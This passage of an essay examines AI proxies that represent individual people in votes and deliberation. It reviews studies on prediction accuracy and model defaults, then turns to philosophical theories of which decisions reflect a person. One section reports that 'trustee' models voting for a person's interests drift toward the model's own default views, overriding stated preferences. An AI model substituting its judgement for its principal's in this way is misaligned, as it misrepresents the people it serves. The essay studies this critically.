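*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) examines whether choices alone can reveal what a person's deliberate system prefers. In its model, the deliberate system makes each choice with probability α and picks the best available option. Otherwise, an automatic system chooses at random, favouring options that are familiar or eye-catching.

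With only two options, we can't tell from a person's choices which one her deliberate system prefers. For example, the levy voter supports the levy 70 per cent of the time when calm and 20 per cent when strained. This would happen if her deliberate system always favours the levy, her automatic system favours it 10 per cent of the time, and strain cuts the deliberate system's share of her votes from two thirds to one ninth. It would also happen if her deliberate system always opposes the levy, her automatic system favours it 80 per cent of the time, and strain makes her think harder, raising the deliberate system's share from one eighth to three quarters.

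If the model is right, adding a third option to a pair can reveal which of the original two the deliberate system prefers. The automatic system will choose both original options less often, but the deliberate system will pick its favourite as often as before, unless the new option is better. The favourite will therefore be chosen more often relative to the other original option. If only the automatic system were choosing, the ratio between the two would stay the same.

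Masatlioglu and Vu give an example with four options in which the deliberate system controls a fifth of the choices. That system ranks the first option highest, but people choose it less often than each alternative when only two or three options are available: 40 per cent of the time in any pair and about 31 per cent in any three. When all four are available, the model predicts that the first option will be the most popular, with 28 per cent against 24 for each of the others. A proxy could therefore learn more from people's choices among several policies than from yes-or-no votes, although it would need many choices from each person.

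This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the deliberate system never makes mistakes. The evidence for the model is also limited. Masatlioglu and Vu fitted it to 88 people's choices between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones. It fitted much better than the logistic model, but it used four adjustable numbers to match only six percentages. People also chose only between pairs of options, and the deliberate ranking can't be inferred from such choices, so the good fit doesn't confirm the ranking Masatlioglu and Vu assumed.

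The deliberate system's ranking puts 7 guilders in one week above 10 guilders in seven weeks, while the fitted automatic system leans towards the larger, later sums. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive side is short-sighted instead. A proxy built to follow the deliberate self would therefore be impatient on the first account and patient on the second.

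## Tests of AI systems that stand in for individual people

A builder who can't establish what a person really wants can still test whether a proxy does what that person would do. Most tests so far compare an AI's answers with answers the person has already given. One team has argued that tests should compare outcomes instead.

### Matching the outcome

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) see two problems with requiring an AI to act exactly as the person would in every situation. They think this standard is too strict, because two wordings of the same objection usually lead to the same decision, but also too lax, because small differences can build up when participants respond to one another over several rounds.

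They propose running the group's decision twice, once with the person taking part and once with the AI in their place. The AI is a good representative if the two runs are worth the same to the participants on average:

Gap = the largest difference between E[Q(ω)] and E[Q(ω′)]

Here ω is the outcome with the person, ω′ is the outcome with the AI, Q scores how good an outcome is for each participant, and E averages over chance. The largest difference is taken over all the decision procedures and scores under consideration, and a perfect representative has a gap of zero.

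How demanding this test is depends on the procedures. If Ana's neighbours split 20 to 9 over the courtyard, a proxy that votes the wrong way for her wouldn't change the result, but if they split 14 to 14, it would. In lopsided votes, a proxy that learned from Ana's rested decisions and one that learned from her exhausted decisions would both get a perfect score.

Under this definition, the proxy must match the person's behaviour, whatever state produced it. If a builder counts tiredness as part of the situation, a proxy voting on Thursday would have to reproduce Ana's tired vote. Any difference in outcome counts as a failure, even one that helps her. A proxy that took into account the clause about locking the laundry room when it voted would be a worse representative by this standard.

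Jarrett's team tested the idea with records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, read a draft consensus statement from an AI mediator, and wrote a critique of it. The mediator then revised the statement. The researchers replaced only the critiques. They fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022, on some participants' critiques, then had the models write critiques for other participants on other questions.

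When models without this training wrote the critiques, the revised statements were clearly worth less to the participants, while the fine-tuned models caused little or no loss. Replacing one person's critique made much less difference than replacing everyone's, and Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tended to disregard critiques that were out of line with the rest. A poor representative can therefore look adequate because its critiques have little effect on the revised statement.

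In one example, a participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed with the draft, while the larger one kept the warning. Another model, rather than the participants, estimated how much each person would agree with the new statements. The researchers say they built these representatives for simulations, not to replace people in real decisions.

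### Predicting a person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of individual prediction, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and institutions, and took it again two weeks later. The results below come from a later version of the project that uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, except where the table names another.

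The researchers gave the model information about one person and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped questions that overlapped too much with the interview or with one another.

| Basis for the prediction | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
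| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Predictions from the interview closed half of the gap between that guess and people's agreement with themselves, and predictions from the interview and survey together closed two thirds. The fine-tuned model did better still, but it had learned from other participants' answers to the test questions, and a proxy would not have such answers for a new ballot question.

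Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people give the same answers when asked again. Here that ratio is 0.92 for the interview and survey together. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 0.86 from the same project. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes digital twins of about 2,000 Americans, built from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, compared with 81.7 per cent for people answering the questions again, a ratio of about 0.88. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini was 69.6 per cent accurate in the same tests.

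These ratios are less impressive than they sound. In Park's test, always guessing the most common answer would score 0.75. The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose a voter supports a policy nine times out of ten, at random. Two of her answers will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts support will be right 90 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

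The ratio is also hard to interpret when a person's state changes between the two surveys. If Ana is rested for the first survey and exhausted for the second, any change in her answers lowers her agreement with herself. A model that matched her first answers then gets a higher ratio, although it is no more accurate. Park and colleagues also scored their models against the second set of answers and found the same ranking of methods, but an average over a thousand people can't show how well the models did for those who were tired on one of the two days.

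The interviews did not improve predictions of what people did with money. Participants played five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with or entrust to someone. The average prediction error was 0.27 using demographic details and 0.29 using the interview and survey. People's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between two rounds. The simulated players also made choices closer to the most profitable ones than real people did. A vote on a bus levy expresses an attitude but also commits the voter's own money, so it isn't obvious which of the two results applies.

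### Stereotypes and small gains

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives a less favourable estimate. Its accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so random answers scored 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, only modestly below twins with full profiles. Full profiles improved the correlation between twins' and people's answers, but the correlation remained modest. On 105 of 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average. The results suggest the twins may have relied mostly on demographic stereotypes.

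*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models predict people's personality scores, in some cases from the people's own writing. Most models' predictions stayed close to the average person's scores or to the model's own defaults. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. Because most people are near the average, a model that predicts average scores for everyone can have a low average error. It is least accurate for unusual people, who probably have the most to gain from a proxy of their own.

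The Brazilian trial of augmented democracy has a similar weakness. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), includes a chapter on the trial, but that chapter is based on the 2024 article. The best model was LLaMA-2 7B, which scored about six points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are old, and newer ones might do better on the same data.

The thesis compares the models with the simple rule that people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their own side. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The models had also learned something beyond party loyalty, because they did better than chance when both proposals came from the same candidate and the rule cannot predict a choice.

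But they had learned it from other participants, so two people with the same profile would get the same predictions, regardless of their past choices or how well they had slept. For a proxy of this kind, it hardly matters whether the individual's own training data comes from considered decisions or from ones made under stress and fatigue. All six models were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for non-graduates.

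Predictions like these are better suited to estimating what a group wants than what each member wants. The responses of a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the policies were in the full sample. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 per cent. A system could therefore forecast an electorate's preferences fairly well and still misrepresent many of its members.

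### Voting for someone's long-term interests

All of these systems predict what a person would say. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models that vote for what would benefit the person instead. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans, including each person's job, income and party. Four models then voted on each person's behalf on ten contested policies and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Every policy also appeared in an opposite wording.

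As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how good each result would be for the person in the short and the long term. The researchers then combined the scores for each option:

Score = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

The vote goes to the option with the higher score, and w is the weight on the long term. A second version scored six five-year periods and discounted the later ones by an adjustable amount.

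Maria, one of the fictional voters, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, Claude scored universal healthcare 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scored not having it 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. The weighted totals are equal when w, the weight on the long term, is one half, so the trustee votes no when w is lower and yes when it is higher.

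Margaret is also a Republican, in poor health, and GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a state pension for everyone because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension 85 and 90, against 50 and 40 without it, so it votes yes whatever the value of w, and the longer time horizon doesn't change her vote. The trustee prompts were about how much she would benefit, and her convictions about what government should do had little effect on the answer. A trustee would have the same problem representing someone who votes to raise her own taxes to help other people.

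The table gives results for trustees weighted heavily towards the long term. A model's default is its answer when asked, with no biography, whether a policy would benefit society. All four favoured more immigration by default. (The paper does not give the Claude version numbers.)

| Model | Matches the default on contested policies: delegate | Trustee | Supports more immigration: delegate | Trustee |
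|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% | 59% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% | 66% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% | 64% | 100% |

When the wording was reversed, GPT-4o as a trustee opposed cutting immigration in 93 per cent of votes, up from 70 per cent as a delegate, so its immigration result isn't just a habit of answering yes. GPT-4o mini was much less coherent. As a trustee, it backed both higher tariffs on most imports (97 per cent of the time) and low tariffs (every time).

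Much of the change came from Republican profiles. On contested policies, the votes the models cast for them matched the default 19 per cent of the time when the models acted as delegates and 62 per cent when they acted as trustees. For Democrats the figure fell from 92 to 86 per cent. It rose from 54 to 76 per cent for people earning under $50,000, and from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000.

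On policies with an expert consensus, the trustees generally moved towards the experts. Average support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit of trustees, in exchange for more bias on contested questions. But the models' defaults matched the experts' views on almost every one of these policies. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the shift came from weighing the evidence well or from drifting to a default that happened to be right. Separating the two would require testing issues on which the default is wrong.

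Agreement with the default isn't proof of bias either. A model might generally produce answers in favour of a state pension and also be correct that Margaret would be better off with one, but nobody can check because Margaret isn't a real person. No real voters took part, so the experiment doesn't show that the delegates predicted votes correctly or that the trustees served anyone's interests.

The trustee's vote also shouldn't be treated as Margaret's considered decision, because it is based on an estimate of what will be good for her, not on what she would decide after a night's sleep and a careful reading of the pension bill. She might well read the bill and still vote no. A builder who replaced the votes she cast under strain with the trustee's estimates would be substituting the model's judgement for hers.

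### When the model fills the gaps

A model's defaults can also affect a proxy that only has to express its user's views, if the proxy has too little information about the user. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on their deliberation platform, which used Gemini 3 Flash preview. An agent on the platform can write an opinion from its stored memory of the user or interview the user on the topic first. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

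The 766 opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 that followed an interview. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a variety of models, averaged 0.747, so the similarity is probably not peculiar to Gemini. Opinions tended to be slightly more similar when agents had longer user profiles in memory.

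This is weak evidence about accuracy, because it covers only thirty-three opinions and people willing to sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. Low and colleagues call diversity an imperfect proxy for faithful representation, since a group of users may actually agree. Still, the results are consistent with the suspicion that a model gives its own default answer when the memory has nothing on the topic.

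Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The platform's reminder emails can also miss errors, because a model selects which action to highlight by comparing it with the stored memory. If that memory came from an exhausted user, an opinion that repeats it will look faithful. An edit could correct the agent's mistake, record a change of mind, or reflect that the user is more tired than last time, and the platform can't distinguish between these.

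Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a simple formula for how defaults fill gaps:

Proxy's expected view = λ × person's view + (1 − λ) × model's default

The weight λ runs from 0, when the person has revealed nothing, to 1, when they have revealed everything. The model is theoretical, and no human data support its exact form, but it helps show what can go wrong when a builder discards decisions made under strain.

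In an invented example, a voter's support for a bus levy is 20 out of 100 when she is calm and 50 when she is strained, and the model's default is 70. Strained decisions make up 30 per cent of her record, so its average is 29. With λ = 0.8, the proxy's view is 0.8 × 29 + 0.2 × 70, or about 37. The builder then removes the strained decisions to get closer to her calm view of 20. The remaining record averages 20, but it is smaller, so λ may fall. If λ falls to 0.6, the proxy's view becomes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40, which is further from her calm view than before. If λ falls only to 0.7, the proxy's view is 35, which is closer than before.

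Whether to filter out decisions made under strain therefore depends partly on how much data would remain and how far the model's default answers are from the person's views. A builder could test the effect of filtering by having the proxy answer the same questions with all the person's data, without the strained decisions, and with no personal data. If removing the strained decisions moves the proxy's answers towards those it gives with no personal data, the model is probably falling back on its defaults.

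Chen and colleagues also work out how much people would reveal if revealing took effort. Someone whose views are close to the default can be represented well after saying little, while someone whose views are far from it has to do more work. People on opposite sides of the default reveal more than people on the same side, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away from their own view. The analysis assumes that the effort is equally burdensome for everyone. A nurse on night shifts has less time to train a proxy than a retired neighbour, so the model's default would probably make up more of her proxy's position.

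### Rested and strained training data

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, come closest to addressing which decisions a proxy should learn from. They propose AI representatives for people who own shares through funds, and point out that an investor short of time may vote differently from one who can study the issue. They suggest the AI could eventually predict how the investor would vote with much more time and knowledge. This is a proposal, and the check they describe compares predictions with investors' actual votes, so a proxy could pass it by copying rushed decisions. To test whether the AI can predict better-informed votes, researchers would have to give some investors the extra time and information, then compare their votes with the AI's predictions.

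None of the experiments described above reports varying people's stress, hunger or sleep while collecting the data for their AI representatives, so the results don't directly measure how much a proxy's votes depend on its principal's state. Other researchers may have varied these conditions.

Researchers could test whether fatigue changes what a proxy learns by asking people who work rotating shifts to answer policy questions both after a normal night's sleep and after a night shift, in random order. They would build two proxies for each person, one from the rested answers and one from the same number of tired answers, and test both on new answers from each state. If each proxy better predicted answers from its own state, that would show that people choose differently when tired, in a way a proxy can learn. If the rested proxy better predicted both, the tired answers would probably be noisier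 or express weaker versions of the same preferences. If the proxies did equally well, comparing them with a third built without personal data would help show whether fatigue made no difference or the model had relied on its defaults.

Such an experiment would need many people. With 150 test questions and accuracy of about 70 per cent, the score for one person's proxy has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a difference of a few points between Ana's two proxies could easily be due to chance.

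## Whether reflection makes a decision more one's own

An experiment with shift workers could show how Ana's tired votes differ from her rested ones, but not which of them represent her. A common argument for preferring the rested votes is that a proxy should represent the person, some desires represent a person better than others, and reflection shows which ones do. If all three claims are right, a builder should train the proxy on what people approve of when they think about it.

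Anyone who wants a proxy will probably accept the first step. The other two come from philosophers' theories of free will and responsibility, so it is fairer to judge those theories on that subject before applying them to votes.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of this view in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in Gary Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982). People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and can also have second-order desires, which are desires about those desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move one to act.

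Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own, because he had sided against it. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict and plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He couldn't have refrained, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own.

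In Frankfurt's sense, a desire can belong to a person without being good or surviving careful thought. The willing addict's craving counts as the addict's own, though it is no healthier or more sensible than the unwilling addict's. Frankfurt also allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, and that some people act on the desires they want to act on without any forethought.

### Watson's objection

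In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. If two desires conflict, adding a third that favours one of them increases the number of competing desires, but it doesn't explain why the third is more the person's own. Someone could also be a wanton about their second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails, and appealing to third-order desires raises the same problem.

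Frankfurt had anticipated this regress of higher-order desires. He thought that once a person commits decisively to a desire, no further question about higher orders remains. Watson called this arbitrary because it ends the regress without explaining what gives the commitment its authority. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt concentrates more on this problem in his later articles, where he explains having the will one wants as identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's higher-order attitudes rather than others.

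Watson's alternative was to distinguish wanting something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees even a small reason to act on the urge. In Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends they would say, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make for a good and defensible life. People act unfreely when something other than their values moves them against their judgement.

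This at least partly answers the question Watson put to Frankfurt. People can reject one of their values only by appealing to others, and someone who rejected all of them would have no point of view left to judge from. But that argument supports treating a person's values as a whole as their own, not any particular value. Watson also admitted that coherent life plans are "something of a fiction" for most people, and that his account, like Frankfurt's, has trouble with attitudes produced by indoctrination.

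People value eating partly because they get hungry, and Watson thought that someone who lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hunger would have lost something. He did not consider bodily desires suspect, but he distinguished cases like hunger from desires that temporarily colour a person's judgement. A person who values food when hungry still thinks, after dinner, that hungry people have reason to eat. When a desire colours someone's judgement, they think its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts, and they are likely to regret its influence afterwards.

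### Bratman on plans and policies

Michael Bratman looked for authority in plans instead. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) begins with three features of human agents. They reflect on their motives, they make plans and policies, and they see themselves as lasting through time and carrying out long projects. The most important policies in his theory are about one's own deliberation. For example, a man might adopt a policy of giving his old resentment no weight in decisions about his brother.

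A policy like this guides what a person does over time, whereas a desire, such as a wish for coffee, may pass without affecting the next day. Someone who plans to become a nurse enrols on a course, saves money, turns down other jobs and continues her training the next year. On a view that goes back to John Locke, psychological links of this kind make the student and the later nurse one person. Bratman argues that policies can represent where a person stands because they help connect that person's thoughts and actions over time, which an isolated higher-order desire does not do.

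Plans also settle choices that a person's values leave open. A woman may think nursing and teaching are equally worthwhile and still be committed to nursing, and a list of what she thinks is good would not include that commitment.

A policy can be useful in general but pointless in a particular case. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman accepts that the practical benefits of planning don't fully explain why someone should stick to a plan on a given occasion. He adds that consistency, coherence and stability over time are among the conditions for governing oneself. That gives people a reason not to drop their plans whenever their mood changes, though people who govern themselves also change their minds.

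Bratman gives the example of a pianist who dines with a friend before performing. Each evening he plans to have one glass of wine, but when the friend offers a second, he thinks it would be worth it. Bratman defends sticking to the plan partly because the pianist will be glad afterwards that he did. However, this reason relies on how the pianist sees the matter when nobody is offering him wine.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

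Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman give a large role to attitudes that a person can state and stand by. Nomy Arpaly argues that such attitudes can misrepresent the person. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, though he has learned to regard this as stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim and then feels that he has done wrong.

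In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Jonathan Bennett described Huck's case as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, which he insisted is a feeling, not a moral judgement. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that Huck responds to a good moral reason, Jim's humanity, although he can't recognise it as one. Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement akrasia, and Huck's case is "inverse akrasia" because his judgement is bad and his action is good. Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that such actions can be rational and praiseworthy even if the person never endorses the motive on reflection.

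Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a theory of the self built on cases like Huck Finn's, Chandra Sripada's view that a person's deep self consists of what they care about. On this view, people care about something when they are motivated by it, are committed to keeping that motivation, tend to judge it favourably and have emotions that rise and fall with how it fares. People can be wrong about what they care about, as Huck is when he thinks his conscience is the best part of him.

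Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw from it, especially given the last part, in which Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needless scheme for freeing Jim. This matters for Twain's readers, but Arpaly's argument depends only on someone like her Huck being possible.

Watson could reply that Huck's belief in slavery was never one of his values. Watson discusses people who were brought up to think divorce wicked and still recoil from it after they stop seeing any reason to stay married. He doesn't count this aversion as a value because it comes from upbringing alone. But Huck sincerely accepts what he has learned, and nothing in the scene suggests that he would have changed his mind if he had been calmer.

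A better reply is that readers may be judging that Huck's action is good, not that it is his own. If a man with kind convictions and a lasting cruel streak gave in to the cruelty one day, few people would say that he had shown who he really was, although the case has the same structure as Huck's. The experiments on the "true self" found this bias towards whatever the observer thinks is good.

Rudy-Hiller changes the story so that Huck overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. This Huck seems clearly to blame, although by hypothesis he has acted against everything he cares about. A defender of the deep self could say that this Huck must care a little about property or obedience. Rudy-Hiller answers that people can feel bound by a rule that means nothing to them, like someone who has kept kosher since childhood and one day realises that they don't care about it. If he is right, people are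 answerable for their considered judgements even when those judgements poorly reflect what they care about.

Bennett himself supplied the strongest defence of reflection. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Here Was One, he says that principles embody a person's best feelings and carry that person through anger or depression, when their feelings are "at less than their best". Huck's sympathy protects Jim that day, but Huck has no principles to fall back on if he loses his temper with Jim a week later.

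Huck's case therefore shows that what people say on reflection is fallible evidence of what they care about. It gives much less reason to trust a passing impulse, because Huck's loyalty to Jim had grown over their long journey together.

### Schelling's two selves

The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that one side of a divided person should automatically outrank the other. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he recalls an early film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab understands what is at stake and begs them to stop, and nobody in the audience thinks they should.

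Schelling first took this for an easy case, but then noticed that only one of the person's selves was judging it. "I write only when I am awake," he says of people who can't get out of bed, so the self that would rather sleep "goes unrepresented". Someone who says that in Ahab's place they would want to be burned also says so without fear, because nobody is about to burn them. Ahab's thanks afterwards wouldn't settle the question either. Schelling asks what a grateful patient should do on hearing that the other leg is infected too. He might want to withdraw his thanks, for fear that his rescuers will take them as permission to do it again.

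A patient's wishes may also alternate, with one plea at night and the opposite plea by day. The night self may be trapped in a gloom that ends at dawn, or the day self may have a short memory. Schelling suggests that looking for the authentic self may be a mistake, because both can be authentic. If so, the problem is one of dealing fairly with two selves that have opposite needs. (He was cautious about whether there really are two selves, and committed himself only to the claim that people sometimes act as if there were.)

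Schelling also reports a reply from the philosopher Jon Elster. Usually only one of the selves plans ahead to restrict the other, which is absorbed in the present episode, and Elster proposed using this difference to identify the authentic self. Bratman's theory gives the difference some importance, but being good at planning doesn't entitle a self to control the other. Schelling uses the case of someone with anorexia, who may control her eating with great discipline, to show that we don't always sympathize with the self that imposes restraint.

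In his lecture, Schelling distinguishes divided selves from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer wants it to suit their winter preferences, and so treats their different moods impartially. A guest who pays extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected wants to stop himself from acting on a preference he expects to have that night. Schelling thinks that divided people have no impartial self to settle such conflicts. But a person can be divided about watching late films and not about holidays, so we can ask, on each subject, whether they want their later preferences to count. A considered decision has a good claim to represent the whole person if it gives weight to what they need in other states, but a poor one if the calm self is just one side of the conflict.

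### What each theory would have a proxy learn from

| Theory | Training data it favours |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt: desires a person wants to be moved by | Votes from any state, with the person's own account of which motives they wanted to act on |
| Watson: values | Calm, candid statements of what is worth doing, including what matters when one is tired or hungry |
| Bratman: plans and policies | Long-standing commitments, and rules the person has adopted about what should count in their decisions |
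| Arpaly and Sripada: responsiveness and cares | Conduct and emotional reactions over a long period and in many states, with less weight on stated principles |
| Schelling: two authentic selves | Decisions from every state, labelled and kept apart, with neither state as the default |

Only Watson's theory clearly favours calm answers, and it does so because he included coolness in his description of what values are. A builder who cites the theory as evidence that the calm self has authority would be making a circular argument.

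Even so, Watson suggests a useful question about Ana's vote to close the courtyard. When she is rested, a proxy can ask her whether quiet evenings are worth having in the weeks when she works nights. If she says yes, her Thursday vote drew on something she values, even though she was exhausted. If she says the noise only ever seems important at midnight and she always regrets minding it, tiredness probably coloured her judgement. Either answer is still partly a guess, because she is rested when she gives it and the question is about weeks when she is tired.

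On Frankfurt's theory, the builder would ask Ana whether she wants her longing for sleep to decide how she votes. But her answer may also depend on when the proxy asks. She may want that on Thursday but not on Sunday. Bratman's emphasis on stability helps here, because a policy Ana has kept through many night shifts is more clearly her own than either answer. But few people adopt policies about their own political deliberation, so a builder would usually have to rely on indirect evidence, such as ten years of work for a tenants' union.

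Arpaly's argument gives a reason to be wary of training a proxy on interviews. A proxy that learned from what Huck said he believed would have voted to send runaways back. But learning from conduct is also unreliable, because how people act in private is an uncertain guide to their views on public policy. A man who pays his neighbour's heating bill every winter while arguing against a public hardship fund may be an inverse akratic, or he may consistently believe that help should come from neighbours. Under Sripada's theory, not every vote cast under strain would count as the person's own. If Ana taps a button after four seconds to make a notification go away, what she cares about may not have influenced her choice.

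Schelling says that a drowsy person may be their usual self "with something subtracted", while an excited person sees some of their preferences as too prominent. When Ana skims past the clause about the laundry room because she is tired, she misses something she would want to know, but she has no separate interests as a tired person that need fair treatment. Her need for sleep is different, because it is an interest she has when tired and may neglect when rested.

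### Endorsed decisions and calm decisions

Reflective endorsement means approving, on reflection, of one's own desire or decision. A person can reflectively endorse a decision they made under stress, or fail to endorse one they made calmly, so endorsement is distinct from having been calm when deciding, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a driver kills a man's daughter at a crossing, and three weeks later the father votes for a lower speed limit. Grief affects his vote, so the decision is strained by the definition used here. A year later he says that he had never thought properly about speeding cars before her death, and that he would vote the same way again. Now suppose a flat owner, rested and unhurried, reads the plans for a homeless hostel on his street, thinks about them overnight and votes against it to protect the price of his flat. Later he is ashamed of the vote, although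 he had correctly estimated the hostel's effect on the price.

Charles Taylor, in another essay in Watson's collection, helps to explain the flat owner's shame. He distinguishes weighing desires by how much satisfaction they will bring from judging them as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. The flat owner weighed his desires competently, but he rejects having been the kind of person who votes like that. More sleep would not have prevented this.

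A proxy that learned only from calm votes would learn from the vote the flat owner is ashamed of and ignore the one the father stands by. A proxy that learned only from endorsed votes would do the opposite. To build the second proxy, a builder would have to record the person's state when they voted, whether they later approved of the vote, and their state when they approved. That second state matters because people can also endorse a decision in anger, and an angry voter may fully want to act on that anger.

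A person can also approve or disown a decision without acting accordingly. The flat owner may disown his vote out of embarrassment and then vote the same way at the next opportunity, so his later conduct helps show whether he meant what he said.

A proxy has the strongest reason to learn from a vote that the person still approves of when asked again in a different state. If Ana approves of her Thursday vote when she is well rested, and again during her next run of night shifts, none of these theories gives the proxy much reason to discount it. But if she approves of each vote only while she is in the state in which she cast it, asking again won't help, and the builder still faces Schelling's problem of being fair to both the rested and the tired Ana.

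## Whether decisions made under strain count as mistakes

A builder might argue that tired people make more mistakes, which avoids having to decide whether the rested or the tired Ana has authority. A vote is good evidence of what someone values only if they read the question, kept it in mind and worked out what each answer would do. Strain impairs the attention and memory this takes, so on this view a proxy should give less weight to votes cast under strain.

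The argument is weakest in assuming that impaired abilities lead to mistaken votes. In the laboratory, stress impaired working memory but left choices between simple gambles largely unchanged. Even if strain does cause mistakes, a proxy could give tired votes less weight without ignoring them. Suppose Ana ticks the box she doesn't want 5 per cent of the time when rested and 20 per cent of the time when tired, purely at random. A rested "yes" multiplies the odds that she supports a proposal by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), and a tired "yes" multiplies them by 4 (0.8 / 0.2). Three tired "yes" votes on similar proposals would multiply the odds by 64, making them better evidence than one rested "yes". The calculation fails if tiredness always pushes her the same way, because more tired votes would then only repeat the mistake.

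### Rawls's considered judgements

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), the philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known reason for setting some judgements aside. He wanted principles that would describe a person's sense of justice, much as a grammar describes a native speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed. He didn't require these principles to fit judgements that people make hesitantly, when "upset or frightened", or when they stand to gain from the answer. He called the rest considered judgements, which people make when the usual excuses for a mistake don't apply.

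Rawls was writing about judgements of justice, though he thought similar criteria pick out considered judgements of any kind. His exclusion of personal gain is hard to apply to votes. Someone judging whether rent control is just should set aside what they would save, but a tenant voting on it may reasonably count the saving. A builder who applied Rawls's whole list would throw out most votes people cast to defend their own interests. A tenant's fear of eviction may distort her view of what is fair to landlords, but it is also evidence of how much a secure home matters to her.

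Considered judgements can still be wrong, and Rawls expected people to revise some of them after weighing them against general principles. He called the result reflective equilibrium. In one version, people consider only principles close to their existing views and smooth out a few irregularities. In another, they consider every plausible view and all the arguments for it, which may radically change their minds. Rawls thought moral philosophy needs the second version but doubted that anyone could complete it. He also allowed that the result might depend on where people start and the course their reflection takes.

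### Bernheim and Rangel's test for discarding a choice

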